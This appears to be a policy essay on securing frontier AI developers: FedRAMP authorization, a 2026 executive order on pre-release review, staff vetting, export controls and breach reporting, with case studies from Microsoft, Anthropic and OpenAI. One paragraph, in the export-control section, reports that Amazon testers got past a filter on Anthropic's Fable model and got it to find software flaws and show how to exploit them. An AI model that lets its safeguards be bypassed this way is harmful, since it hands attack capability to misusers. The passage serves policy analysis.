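Critics say authorization rewards companies for describing their security well, whether or not it is good. Their strongest example is GCC High, a Microsoft package of email and other cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reconstructed how it was approved from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

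The Justice Department authorised Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing every server that data passed through and where it was encrypted. When Microsoft said this was too difficult, the reviewers offered to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. FedRAMP gave up in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions.

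A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of GCC High in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of its many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. It had little room to refuse, because agencies may use a product while FedRAMP is still reviewing it, and GCC High had already spread through the government and the defence industry.

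Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist, called the outcome "security theater". Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative John Bergin said there was no standard for the drawings FedRAMP wanted.

The reviewers needed the missing diagrams, which makes this a strange example of pointless paperwork. One reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside the system. A company that cannot draw the path its data takes probably cannot be sure it has protected every part of that path. FedRAMP had good reason to ask for the diagrams but lacked the power to insist on them.

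The independent evidence was also weak. Microsoft hired and paid the outside assessors, as FedRAMP's rules provide. According to a former reviewer, two of them privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet.

Defenders of authorization usually reply to critics that without it, nobody is responsible for the risk. NIST's guide lists establishing "responsibility and accountability" for controls among the results of the process. The argument has some merit. After a breach at a start-up, the engineer, her reviewer and the person who wrote the tests can each truthfully say that they were not responsible for the whole system.

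But GCC High also shows how signing for a system can distort an official's judgement. Melinda Rogers had approved the product at the Justice Department, and ProPublica points out that she would have been left with the blame for a serious hack if FedRAMP had withheld its approval. She pressed FedRAMP to finish, and she stands by her department's evaluation. FedRAMP's parent agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), now describes the programme's role as giving agencies enough information to make their own decisions, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Many agencies lack the staff to make those decisions, so they rely on FedRAMP's approval even though FedRAMP leaves the judgement to them, and both depend on an assessor whom the seller pays. An official who signs can take responsibility for the risk only if they understand the system and can still refuse to approve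 it.

### The government's reforms

FedRAMP's largest measured improvement came from reassigning its staff. At the end of 2024, it had more than 80 people, but fewer than 20 worked on assessments, and over a hundred services were waiting. Its director, Pete Waterman, moved almost everyone to final assessments. He said in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026) that the backlog was gone six months later and that the average review had fallen from a year to under 30 days by the end of fiscal 2025. GSA (2025) counted 114 authorizations in that fiscal year by July, more than double the total for the year before.

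The 30 days cover only what FedRAMP (2025) calls the final review. Before that, a company may have spent many months writing its plan, hiring an assessor and looking for a sponsor. The figures also measure only speed, and would be the same whether the office had dropped useless steps or useful ones. Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP, with about two dozen staff and a $10 million budget, had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says oversight has become stronger. Neither side reports how often approved services later suffer breaches that a good review would have prevented, which would help settle the matter.

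FedRAMP 20x, launched in 2025, changes what a company has to submit. Under the old process, a package could run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Under 20x, a company shows that its existing practices meet a set of "key security indicators", and it no longer needs an agency to sponsor it. For example, instead of writing a page explaining that it encrypts stored data, a company can have a program check its storage every day and show reviewers the results. This evidence is more recent than an annual assessment, but the program will miss any server it hasn't been set up to check.

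The pilots were small. About ten providers took part in the first, for low-impact services, and GSA reported four authorisations from it by July 2025. The second, for moderate-impact services, opened on 18 November 2025 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) authorised its first group, limited to three participants, on 6 March 2026, about fifteen weeks after the pilot opened, and six more providers by 27 April. Fifteen weeks is much faster than a year, but FedRAMP had restricted who could apply, and the first three providers each got five to six hours with its leaders before submitting. Assessors liked working closely with the companies but were unsure how deeply to test.

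FedRAMP then opened the process more widely. In its 2026 rules, it replaces the low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D and expects companies to update their packages automatically as their systems change. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and the old process closes to companies in June 2027 (FedScoop, *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*, 2026). In November, Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to complete the full 20x process in Class C, roughly the old moderate level (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 2026). It is unclear whether agencies are ready, since in May most had not yet reviewed a 20x package and many were unsure what to do with one.

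The Defense Department has also worked to reduce a different delay, which occurs when a changed system needs new approval. Since 2022 it has allowed continuous authorization, in which an official approves a team's whole method of building, testing and monitoring software. The team can then release new versions without separate approval for each, though the official can withdraw the authorization if monitoring shows that the risk has grown. In effect, the team can release software much as a start-up does while remaining under government authorization. In September 2025 the department announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which extends automated checks and continuous monitoring across five phases from design to operations.

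There is much less public evidence of what these Pentagon changes have achieved than there is for FedRAMP. *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tyler Sweatt still described the Pentagon as an "Industrial Age organization", though he has an interest in saying so because his company helps to deploy defence software. The article also gives an average of over 12 years to deliver a new capability, but that figure is for major weapons programmes, not software approvals.

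### Anthropic's accidental disclosures

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, which raise the question of whether a formal approval gate would have helped a frontier developer. In March a misconfigured content management system, the software used to prepare and publish web pages, revealed information about a model called Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to. Later that month Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began.

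The source code leak is the easiest of these to prevent. Claude Code reaches customers as a package of files, and the company knows in advance which files belong in it. A short program can compare each package with an approved list and stop the release if it finds a file that isn't on the list. An ATO would add little, because the official would have signed for the tool long before and nobody would seek a new signature for a routine update. Even if somebody did, an official with several hundred pages to read would be less likely than the program to spot a stray file.

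The web system is harder, because a release gate works only when somebody asks to release something, and a wrong setting can publish a draft that nobody decided to release. SP 800-53 has a control for this problem, which requires an organisation to name the people who may post public material, review the material first and check public pages periodically for anything that should not be there. If staff check every 90 days, a mistake made on a random day stays up for 45 days on average. An automatic daily scan would cut the average to half a day. Keeping every new file private until a second person marks it as public would be better still. OpenAI applied the same deny-by-default rule to its internet connections.

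An authorization package for the contractor should at least have listed the connection, and an assessor might have tested it. Neither step would necessarily keep the wrong people from getting valid access.

The essay cites the three lapses as evidence that Anthropic's baseline security is low. They show careless publishing and loose control over a supplier, but they are weaker evidence about how well the weights are protected, since the essay does not report that anyone copied the weights.

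### Thirty days with the government

The United States has no equivalent of an authorization to operate (ATO) for releasing a frontier model to the public. The nearest thing is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, so that they can find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The order expressly states that it does not create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

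Trump's executive order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other national security officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order also requires protections against leaks and insider threats while the government has the model. These reviews are separate from the voluntary testing agreements that some developers have with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

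So the order adopts testing from the government tradition but doesn't require an official's signature. No official accepts the risk of the release or has the power to refuse it. The tests examine what the model could do to other people's computers, so as far as outsiders can tell, a developer could complete the review with poor protection around its own weights.

A 30-day wait is short for government but long for the AI industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model's lead on its capability index lasted a median of about 49 days. A 30-day wait would cut a 49-day lead to 19 days if a rival's release date stayed fixed, but the lead would not change if the rival had to wait equally long. A developer therefore has good reason to accept a review that also binds its competitors, and to resent a voluntary one that they skip. A year-long authorization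 would last more than seven times as long as the median lead.

The real delay may be shorter than 30 days if the developer runs its own final tests at the same time. It may also be longer. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, notes that the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model and that wider release typically follows that stage.

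The order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments, and that the White House accepted their request to continue A/B testing, which compares versions of a model, without government interference during development. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which relays Politico's report, adds that the framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That exemption is odd if the purpose is to catch danger before release, because an open model, unlike a closed one, can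 never be withdrawn once it is released.

A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a published test of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A Semafor column argued that the government has no mature safety standard to conceal, because nobody has one yet, and that the review's real use is to help officials prepare early for what is coming. On that view, customers learn almost nothing about safety from a completed review.

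The government usually publishes its security rules, such as SP 800-53, and guards the list of weaknesses in a particular system. With the frontier framework, the White House has withheld both the rules and the findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so, calling the process "productive". A smaller company cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen. The review is voluntary, but the government could make participation a condition of its contracts. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely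 left out of the preview.

Five Democratic senators proposed a compromise on 3 August. They asked for a public framework and for an unclassified answer to their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk and how a developer could appeal. In September the White House did not indicate when it might publish the framework, and no news outlet appears to have reported its release by early December.

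## Who is trusted with access

Every security control depends on the people who are allowed to bypass it. Government agencies investigate these people for months before trusting them with secrets and keep checking on them afterwards, while start-ups mainly assess whether they are good at the job.

### How an American clearance works

Anyone seeking a security clearance needs a job that requires access to classified information and a sponsor, either a government agency or a company that does classified work for one. The engineer with the profiler therefore couldn't get a clearance just to reassure her employer. The employer would need a classified contract with a role for her in it.

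President Clinton's 1995 order normally limits clearances to American citizens. An agency with a compelling reason may give limited access to a foreigner with special expertise, but only for a particular project, and only to secrets the government would be willing to release to that person's country. Investigators must also be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life. These conditions might work for one visiting physicist, but not for a laboratory that wanted to clear several hundred foreign researchers.

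The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, most of them working for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare her answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her.

An official then decides whether to trust the applicant with access, using thirteen published guidelines. Several concern loyalty and outside pressure, for example whether a foreign government could threaten a close relative. Others concern reliability and cover unpaid debts, heavy drinking, crime and careless handling of protected information. The official should consider the whole person, so a large debt that the applicant disclosed and is repaying may matter less than a small one she hid. Under the 1995 order, any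 remaining doubt counts against her. If the official refuses her, she can ask for the reasons and appeal.

The government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, depending on their clearance level. It has replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which monitors criminal, financial and terrorism-related databases for new risks, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025). Officials can now learn of an arrest years earlier than they would have under the old system. But an engineer who privately agrees to sell a document leaves no trace in these databases, at least until she does something conspicuous with the money.

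The process is slow. Mitch and colleagues noted a substantial backlog at DCSA in 2025, though it had shrunk 24% by May of that year. Agencies can grant an interim clearance after the first checks, which helps candidates with simple histories, but a researcher with relatives in three countries may have to wait for the full investigation. If that took six months, the lead in AI capability could change three times before she started work, based on Epoch AI's median of 49 days between changes.

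### When the owners are foreign

A company also needs its own clearance before it can do classified work. As part of that process, the government examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It checks whether a foreign investor, lender or customer has the power to affect the company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets. This power is a concern even if nobody has ever used it.

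A company with foreign investors can still qualify for classified work. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no seat on the board, a formal resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. The owner can still collect the profits but no longer run the company.

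This test covers a danger that investigations of employees would miss. An investor who wants to know how a model works can ask a director for a briefing without having a badge or a password, and the director may have good business reasons to agree. Frontier developers need so much money that they have many investors to keep happy.

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) protect classified contracts, but a developer's commercial weights are not classified. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommended vetting investors and other people with influence over the company. Mitch and colleagues later compared 126 of the report's measures with five widely used sets of security guidance, including SP 800-53, and found no explicit standard for this vetting, though the five did not include the government's rulebook for classified contractors. Officials therefore have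 a method for dealing with foreign investors, but nobody has adapted it to model weights.

### What a start-up checks

A start-up's hiring process can be demanding without revealing much about a candidate's loyalties. She may face several rounds of technical interviews and a trial task. The company calls her references, confirms that she is allowed to work in the United States, and perhaps pays a commercial firm to check her identity, degrees and criminal record. These checks often take a few days and can expose a false degree, but nobody asks whether she has large debts or has been offered a job by a foreign official.

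A government official must act on a lingering doubt about a candidate, but a private employer that does so may be breaking the law. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, prohibits employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. An employer can check after making a conditional offer, but must consider the individual case before withdrawing it. Federal law also generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

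Some AI companies have gone beyond ordinary hiring checks. Mitch and colleagues mention reports that laboratories had begun vetting staff to prevent intellectual property theft, and that OpenAI was hiring someone in August 2024 to investigate its employees. Few details are public, so outsiders can't tell how thorough this vetting is or whether companies repeat it when someone moves to a more sensitive job.

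### Three ways the government could help

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to vet AI staff, and the ways differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

| Option | What the government does | What the company receives | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Investigates the person fully, then enrols her in continuous vetting | The government's decision on her clearance | Excluded |
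| Tailored investigation | Runs selected checks, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence | An account of the risks, for the company to weigh | Possibly included |
| Pass-fail screening | Searches security databases for names that the company submits | A pass or fail for each category of concern | Not ruled out |

A full clearance would be the most thorough check. The government would have to sponsor people whose work is not connected to a federal contract, on the ground that the work is of national interest. Clearances would also let officials share classified warnings with the company, which is partly why Anthropic has asked for faster ones. But a security chief who learned of a plot in a classified briefing might not be allowed to tell the engineers who could stop it.

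The citizenship rule is the biggest obstacle to full clearances. AI research relies heavily on people born abroad, many of whom are not citizens. Suppose a third of a developer's 3,000 staff are not citizens. If the company required clearances only for the few roles closest to the weights, it could perhaps fill those roles with citizens. If it required clearances for all technical staff, it would have to reassign or dismiss hundreds of people, some of whom invented the techniques it was trying to protect. A foreign rival that had been unable to steal those techniques might then learn them by hiring the people who left.

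A tailored investigation would avoid this problem. DCSA, for example, could look for links to foreign intelligence services, report its findings to the laboratory and let the laboratory decide. The laboratory might learn something from government files that no private investigator could discover. But DCSA would first need new legal authority and new procedures, and the laboratory would need someone able to judge hard-to-interpret intelligence findings, such as a report that an employee's uncle once worked for a foreign ministry.

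Pass-fail screening would be simpler. The laboratory would submit the names of people seeking sensitive roles, and an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would search its databases for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. Chemical plants once had to screen people against a terrorism watchlist in much the same way, and that programme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. Mitch and colleagues do not report how many people the programme screened or wrongly flagged, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy. A watchlist is also better suited to finding known terrorists than a software engineer whom an intelligence service has recently approached.

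Each option would add to the government's workload. DCSA's backlog already delays people who need clearances for government work, and a rush of applications from AI companies could make everyone wait longer. The narrower checks should take less effort, but the government and the laboratories would still have to pay for them.

Privacy is a further objection. The government would collect sensitive information about people who had never applied for a government job, and might pass some of it to their employer. An employee could lose a promotion because of an outdated record she has never seen. Mitch and colleagues recommend clear rules on how long agencies and companies may keep the information and which findings can cost someone a job. The 1995 order gives government candidates a right of appeal, and AI staff would need something similar. This is particularly true under pass-fail screening,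 where even the employer might not know why someone failed.

Government databases also focus on espionage and terrorism, so they may contain nothing about an employee who copies files carelessly or steals them to start her own company.

*Open Questions*, a page of the SL5 standard's first draft, leaves open whether companies can do this vetting alone or whether SL5 requires government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. It also does not settle how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois.

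Private vetting alone seems unlikely to be enough against a state's top-priority operation. The state can give its agent a genuine degree, a clean criminal record and excellent references, and a private investigator will find them all in order. Only a government is likely to know that the professor who wrote one of the references also recruits for an intelligence service, and sometimes the government won't know either. Cleared government employees have leaked secrets too, so official vetting would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

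### Screening 3,000 people

When hostile insiders are rare, even a good check flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom intend to steal or sabotage something, and a check catches half of the hostile insiders but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 1.5 of the three and about 60 of the other 2,997, so only one or two of the roughly 61 people flagged would be hostile.

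A company that dismissed all 61 employees flagged by the check would lose about 60 honest ones and would probably still employ a hostile one. If the check has an independent 50% chance of catching each of the three hostile employees, it catches all three only one time in eight. Passing the check isn't very reassuring either, because it only lowers the chance that an employee is hostile from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000.

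The flags are still useful. One flagged person in 41 is hostile, 24 times the rate in the company as a whole. An investigator with time to look closely at 61 people but not at 3,000 should start with the 61 who were flagged. The company could also ask a flagged employee for an explanation, or keep her away from the weights until somebody has spoken to her, but it shouldn't treat the flag as proof.

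Monitoring can help because it uses different evidence from vetting. Vetting examines a person's history and connections, while monitoring looks for unusual behaviour at work, such as a large download at midnight. The table assumes that the two are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

| When the company opens an inquiry | Honest people flagged | Hostile insiders flagged | Flags that are correct |
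|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting raises a concern | 60 | 1.5 of 3 | 1 in 41 |
| Either vetting or monitoring raises a concern | 119 | 2.25 of 3 | 1 in 54 |
| Both raise a concern | 1.2 | 0.75 of 3 | About 2 in 5 |

No single rule can therefore both catch the most hostile insiders and trouble the fewest honest people. The company could reasonably start a quick, discreet inquiry when either method flags someone, and reserve serious measures for people flagged by both. That requires enough staff to handle about 120 inquiries. If they have time for only 20, a hostile insider's case may wait for months.

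Vetting and monitoring won't be fully independent. An employee who has drawn suspicion may get closer monitoring, and investigators may then find innocent behaviour alarming. An important advantage of monitoring is that it can catch someone who was honest when hired. Linwei Ding worked at Google for about three years before his first known upload, so a hiring check in 2019 might have had nothing to find.

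Narrowing access also makes the flags raised by vetting more likely to be correct. Suppose only 300 of the 3,000 staff can reach the company's most valuable secrets, and all three hostile insiders have worked their way into that group. The same check now wrongly flags about six people instead of 60, and roughly one flag in five is correct. A company with strict need-to-know can investigate each flagged person properly, while one that lets everyone see everything has to vet its whole staff.

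### A licence for foreign employees

Vetting assesses people individually, whereas an export control can exclude everyone without the right legal status. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company may therefore need a licence before an engineer can show a controlled document to a foreign colleague in the same office.

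On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it turned off both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, but the settlement covered only those two models. The department could still impose similar controls on another model or company.

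Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, interviewed Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had organised an open letter against the directive. Stamos traced the trouble to tests by Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models in its data centres and had found ways past a filter meant to block harmful requests to Fable. By his account, Amazon's testers got Fable to find individual software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them, but didn't claim to have produced the complete attacks that Mythos could write. He said other public models would do the same without any filter to bypass.

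Stamos's main complaint was that Anthropic had no written standard to meet. If regulators ground an aircraft, he said, the manufacturer knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again, but Anthropic knew neither. He suggested that officials either had overreacted to a danger they didn't fully understand or were punishing a company they disliked. He was working for an AI security start-up and speaking only four days after the directive, so his view of their motives is mostly guesswork. His complaint about the missing standard is stronger, since Anthropic would have had the same difficulty complying whatever the motive.

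Clearances for Anthropic's staff would probably not have prevented the shutdown. If Stamos was right about the cause, officials were worried about what users could make Fable do, and investigating the company's employees wouldn't have addressed that. DCSA also couldn't have investigated all of Anthropic's foreign customers.

Vetting might still have helped the foreign employees. If officials had already investigated them, the department could have exempted those who passed and let them keep working, perhaps on the filter itself. Full clearances would not have helped, because of the citizenship rule, but tailored investigations might have. Homeland Security Newswire argues for a published framework that bases foreign employees' access on risk. A week before the directive shut out some of the companies' staff, a presidential memorandum had listed help with personnel vetting among the services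 that agencies could offer AI companies.

The question still matters even though the controls are gone. Homeland Security Newswire, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June executive order after the industry objected. Export law can also apply to what a model produces. Someone who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of chemical weapons may receive controlled information in its answers. If the tester is a foreign person, the company may need a licence for that test even when the model is uncontrolled. The company has a better argument for a licence if it has vetted its foreign testers than if it knows only their job titles.

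Nationality is a crude substitute for vetting because it excludes trustworthy foreigners and lets through disloyal citizens. Ordinary export rules also treat permanent residents much like citizens, so a deemed-export rule may not apply to a foreign national with a green card.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had been a permanent resident for about five years when OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

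According to the prosecutors' complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

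The main component of the device, which OpenAI called sophisticated, was a small circuit board that anyone could buy for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Even the least capable attacker on RAND's scale could afford that, but an outsider would have lacked a way into the building.

The room had no camera at the time, so the complaint contains no footage of anyone installing the recorder, and prosecutors rely on other evidence. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). He had allegedly used a company tool to ask where executives and outside partners met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone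 used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely operating an audio recorder.

OpenAI then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say it recorded Alfozan entering on 5 October and looking behind the television. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found his identity card and a similar recorder. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he and his family were due to fly to Saudi Arabia on one-way tickets. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

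Alfozan's lawyer at the time, William Pernik, called the alleged conduct completely out of character and said his client had booked the flight in advance. Pernik stressed in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026) that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He also objected to the focus on Alfozan's nationality. The defence later said electronic devices found in Alfozan's home monitored heat, water use and a cat's litter box.

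The case looked less like espionage in November than it had in October. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on 19 October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project. In November, however, they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

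On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The recordings could hurt him on the charge he actually faces if prosecutors can prove what they are. The material on the computer is harder to interpret, since an engineer may have company secrets for legitimate reasons. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

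Whether a clearance process would have kept Alfozan out of the room depends on whom it covered. As a permanent resident, he couldn't normally have obtained a clearance. If OpenAI had required one for every job in the building, it would have excluded him and every other non-citizen. If it had required clearances only for people who handle weights or attend executive meetings, he might well have had the same job, since he worked on the product team, and nobody had authorised him to use the room anyway. The export rules would probably not have stopped him either, because he had a green card.

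A tailored investigation would have had more to consider. His lawyers said he had travelled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. His online profile listed a position at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, and he had talked on a podcast about eventually returning home. An investigator might have asked him about this, and a rule requiring staff to report foreign job offers might have alerted OpenAI to the royal's approach. But none of it is illegal, and plenty of immigrants visit their families, advise companies back home and hope to return one day. Some of the contacts may have begun after OpenAI hired him. Continuous vetting might have missed them as well, because criminal and financial databases would not normally record a phone call with a prince or an application to a leadership programme.

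His lawyers said he was about to become an American citizen. Citizenship would have removed the formal bar to a clearance, but it would not have changed his travel, contacts or plans.

More ordinary measures might have made more difference. If prosecutors are right, an engineer could walk into the executive conference room even though he had no business there. A lock that opened only for authorised staff would have made that harder, whatever his nationality. Government rooms for classified discussions usually go further and ban personal electronics. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days and identified a suspect from camera footage and records of his searches. It was already collecting much of this information before anyone suspected him.

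## What happens after a breach

After OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, it still had to limit the harm, decide who needed to know and find out how the device had got there. Security staff call this work incident response, which covers containing the damage, telling the people affected, telling the authorities and learning from what went wrong. Government agencies and software companies do all four, but they disagree about which matter most.

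### Four tasks, two orders

Suppose the engineer's profiler has been sending files to an outside server. To contain the damage, the company disconnects the machines that ran it and changes every password it could have read. The company should tell customers whose data was on those machines, and ideally other companies that use the same profiler. It may have to inform a regulator or the FBI. It also needs to find out how the tool got past its checks and why the traffic set off no alarm.

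These tasks interfere with each other. Wiping the machines makes them safe quickly but erases traces that investigators need. A public warning helps other users of the profiler but also alerts the thief, who may start hiding evidence. The engineer who installed the tool will probably say less in an internal review if she expects a prosecutor to read it.

Under government practice, a person or contractor who handles protected information must report a suspected loss to the authorities by a fixed deadline, often before anyone knows how serious it is. Officials then carry out a damage assessment to determine what an adversary could do with the lost material and what plans have to change as a result. They usually keep the findings secret, partly so that the adversary does not learn which of the stolen documents were accurate.

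Software companies prioritize fast repair because customers notice an outage within minutes. Afterwards the engineers write a post-incident review. The review is often blameless, meaning it assumes that whoever made the mistake acted sensibly on the information they had. People admit more when they don't expect punishment, and the company can then fix whatever made the mistake easy. If the fault lies in another company's product, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair (commonly 90 days), and then publishes the flaw. Companies tend to notify the authorities last unless a law requires them to do so sooner.

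The software practice of restoring service first suits an outage better than a theft of secrets. A theft leaves no service to restore, so the company may close the incident just when it should start assessing the damage.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

In early 2023, an intruder took details about OpenAI's technologies from the company's internal messages. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not alert the FBI or the public, according to Fortune (2024). The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

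SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) gives the company's reasons for not reporting the breach. The intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and OpenAI believed he was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, so it saw no threat to national security. No general federal law requires a private company to report the theft of its own secrets, so the decision was probably lawful.

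OpenAI was also poorly placed to make this decision. A company can rarely tell from its own records who an intruder works for or whether they will sell what they took. The FBI might at least have compared the case with others. OpenAI's test was whether anyone else's data had been taken. That suits an online shop better than a frontier developer, whose own technology is the main thing a foreign state would want.

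The breach became part of a dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo, which warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the company had given him a formal warning for taking the memo to board members. The stated reason for his dismissal was that he had leaked a document about safety planning by sharing it with three outside researchers. He said he had checked the document for sensitive material, and that the company had told him he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the earlier memo.

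OpenAI told The New York Times that Leopold Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined.

No public document settles which account is right. Both could be partly true, since sharing the document may have broken a rule and the memo may have made managers less willing to forgive it. Either way, other employees saw a colleague go to the board about security and later lose his job. Some may have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet, though a company relies on its staff to report problems early. California has since tried to reduce this risk with SB 53, its law on frontier models, which includes protections for whistleblowers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

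### Who must report, and when the clock starts

Fixed deadlines take some of these decisions away from the company. Four American rules matter most, though only two are known to be in force.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract clause | In force | 72 hours | Discovery of the incident | Contractors holding sensitive defence information, to the department |
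| Federal critical-infrastructure rule | Law passed in 2022; final rule still unpublished in September 2026 | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | Infrastructure companies, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | Discovery of the incident | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
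| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred | Frontier developers, to the state |

The Pentagon's clause comes closest to the government tradition. A contractor must report a breach within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the department can examine them and assess the damage. The clause covers defence information and the systems that hold or process it. It might therefore not require an AI developer with a Pentagon contract to report the theft of commercial weights from a separate network.

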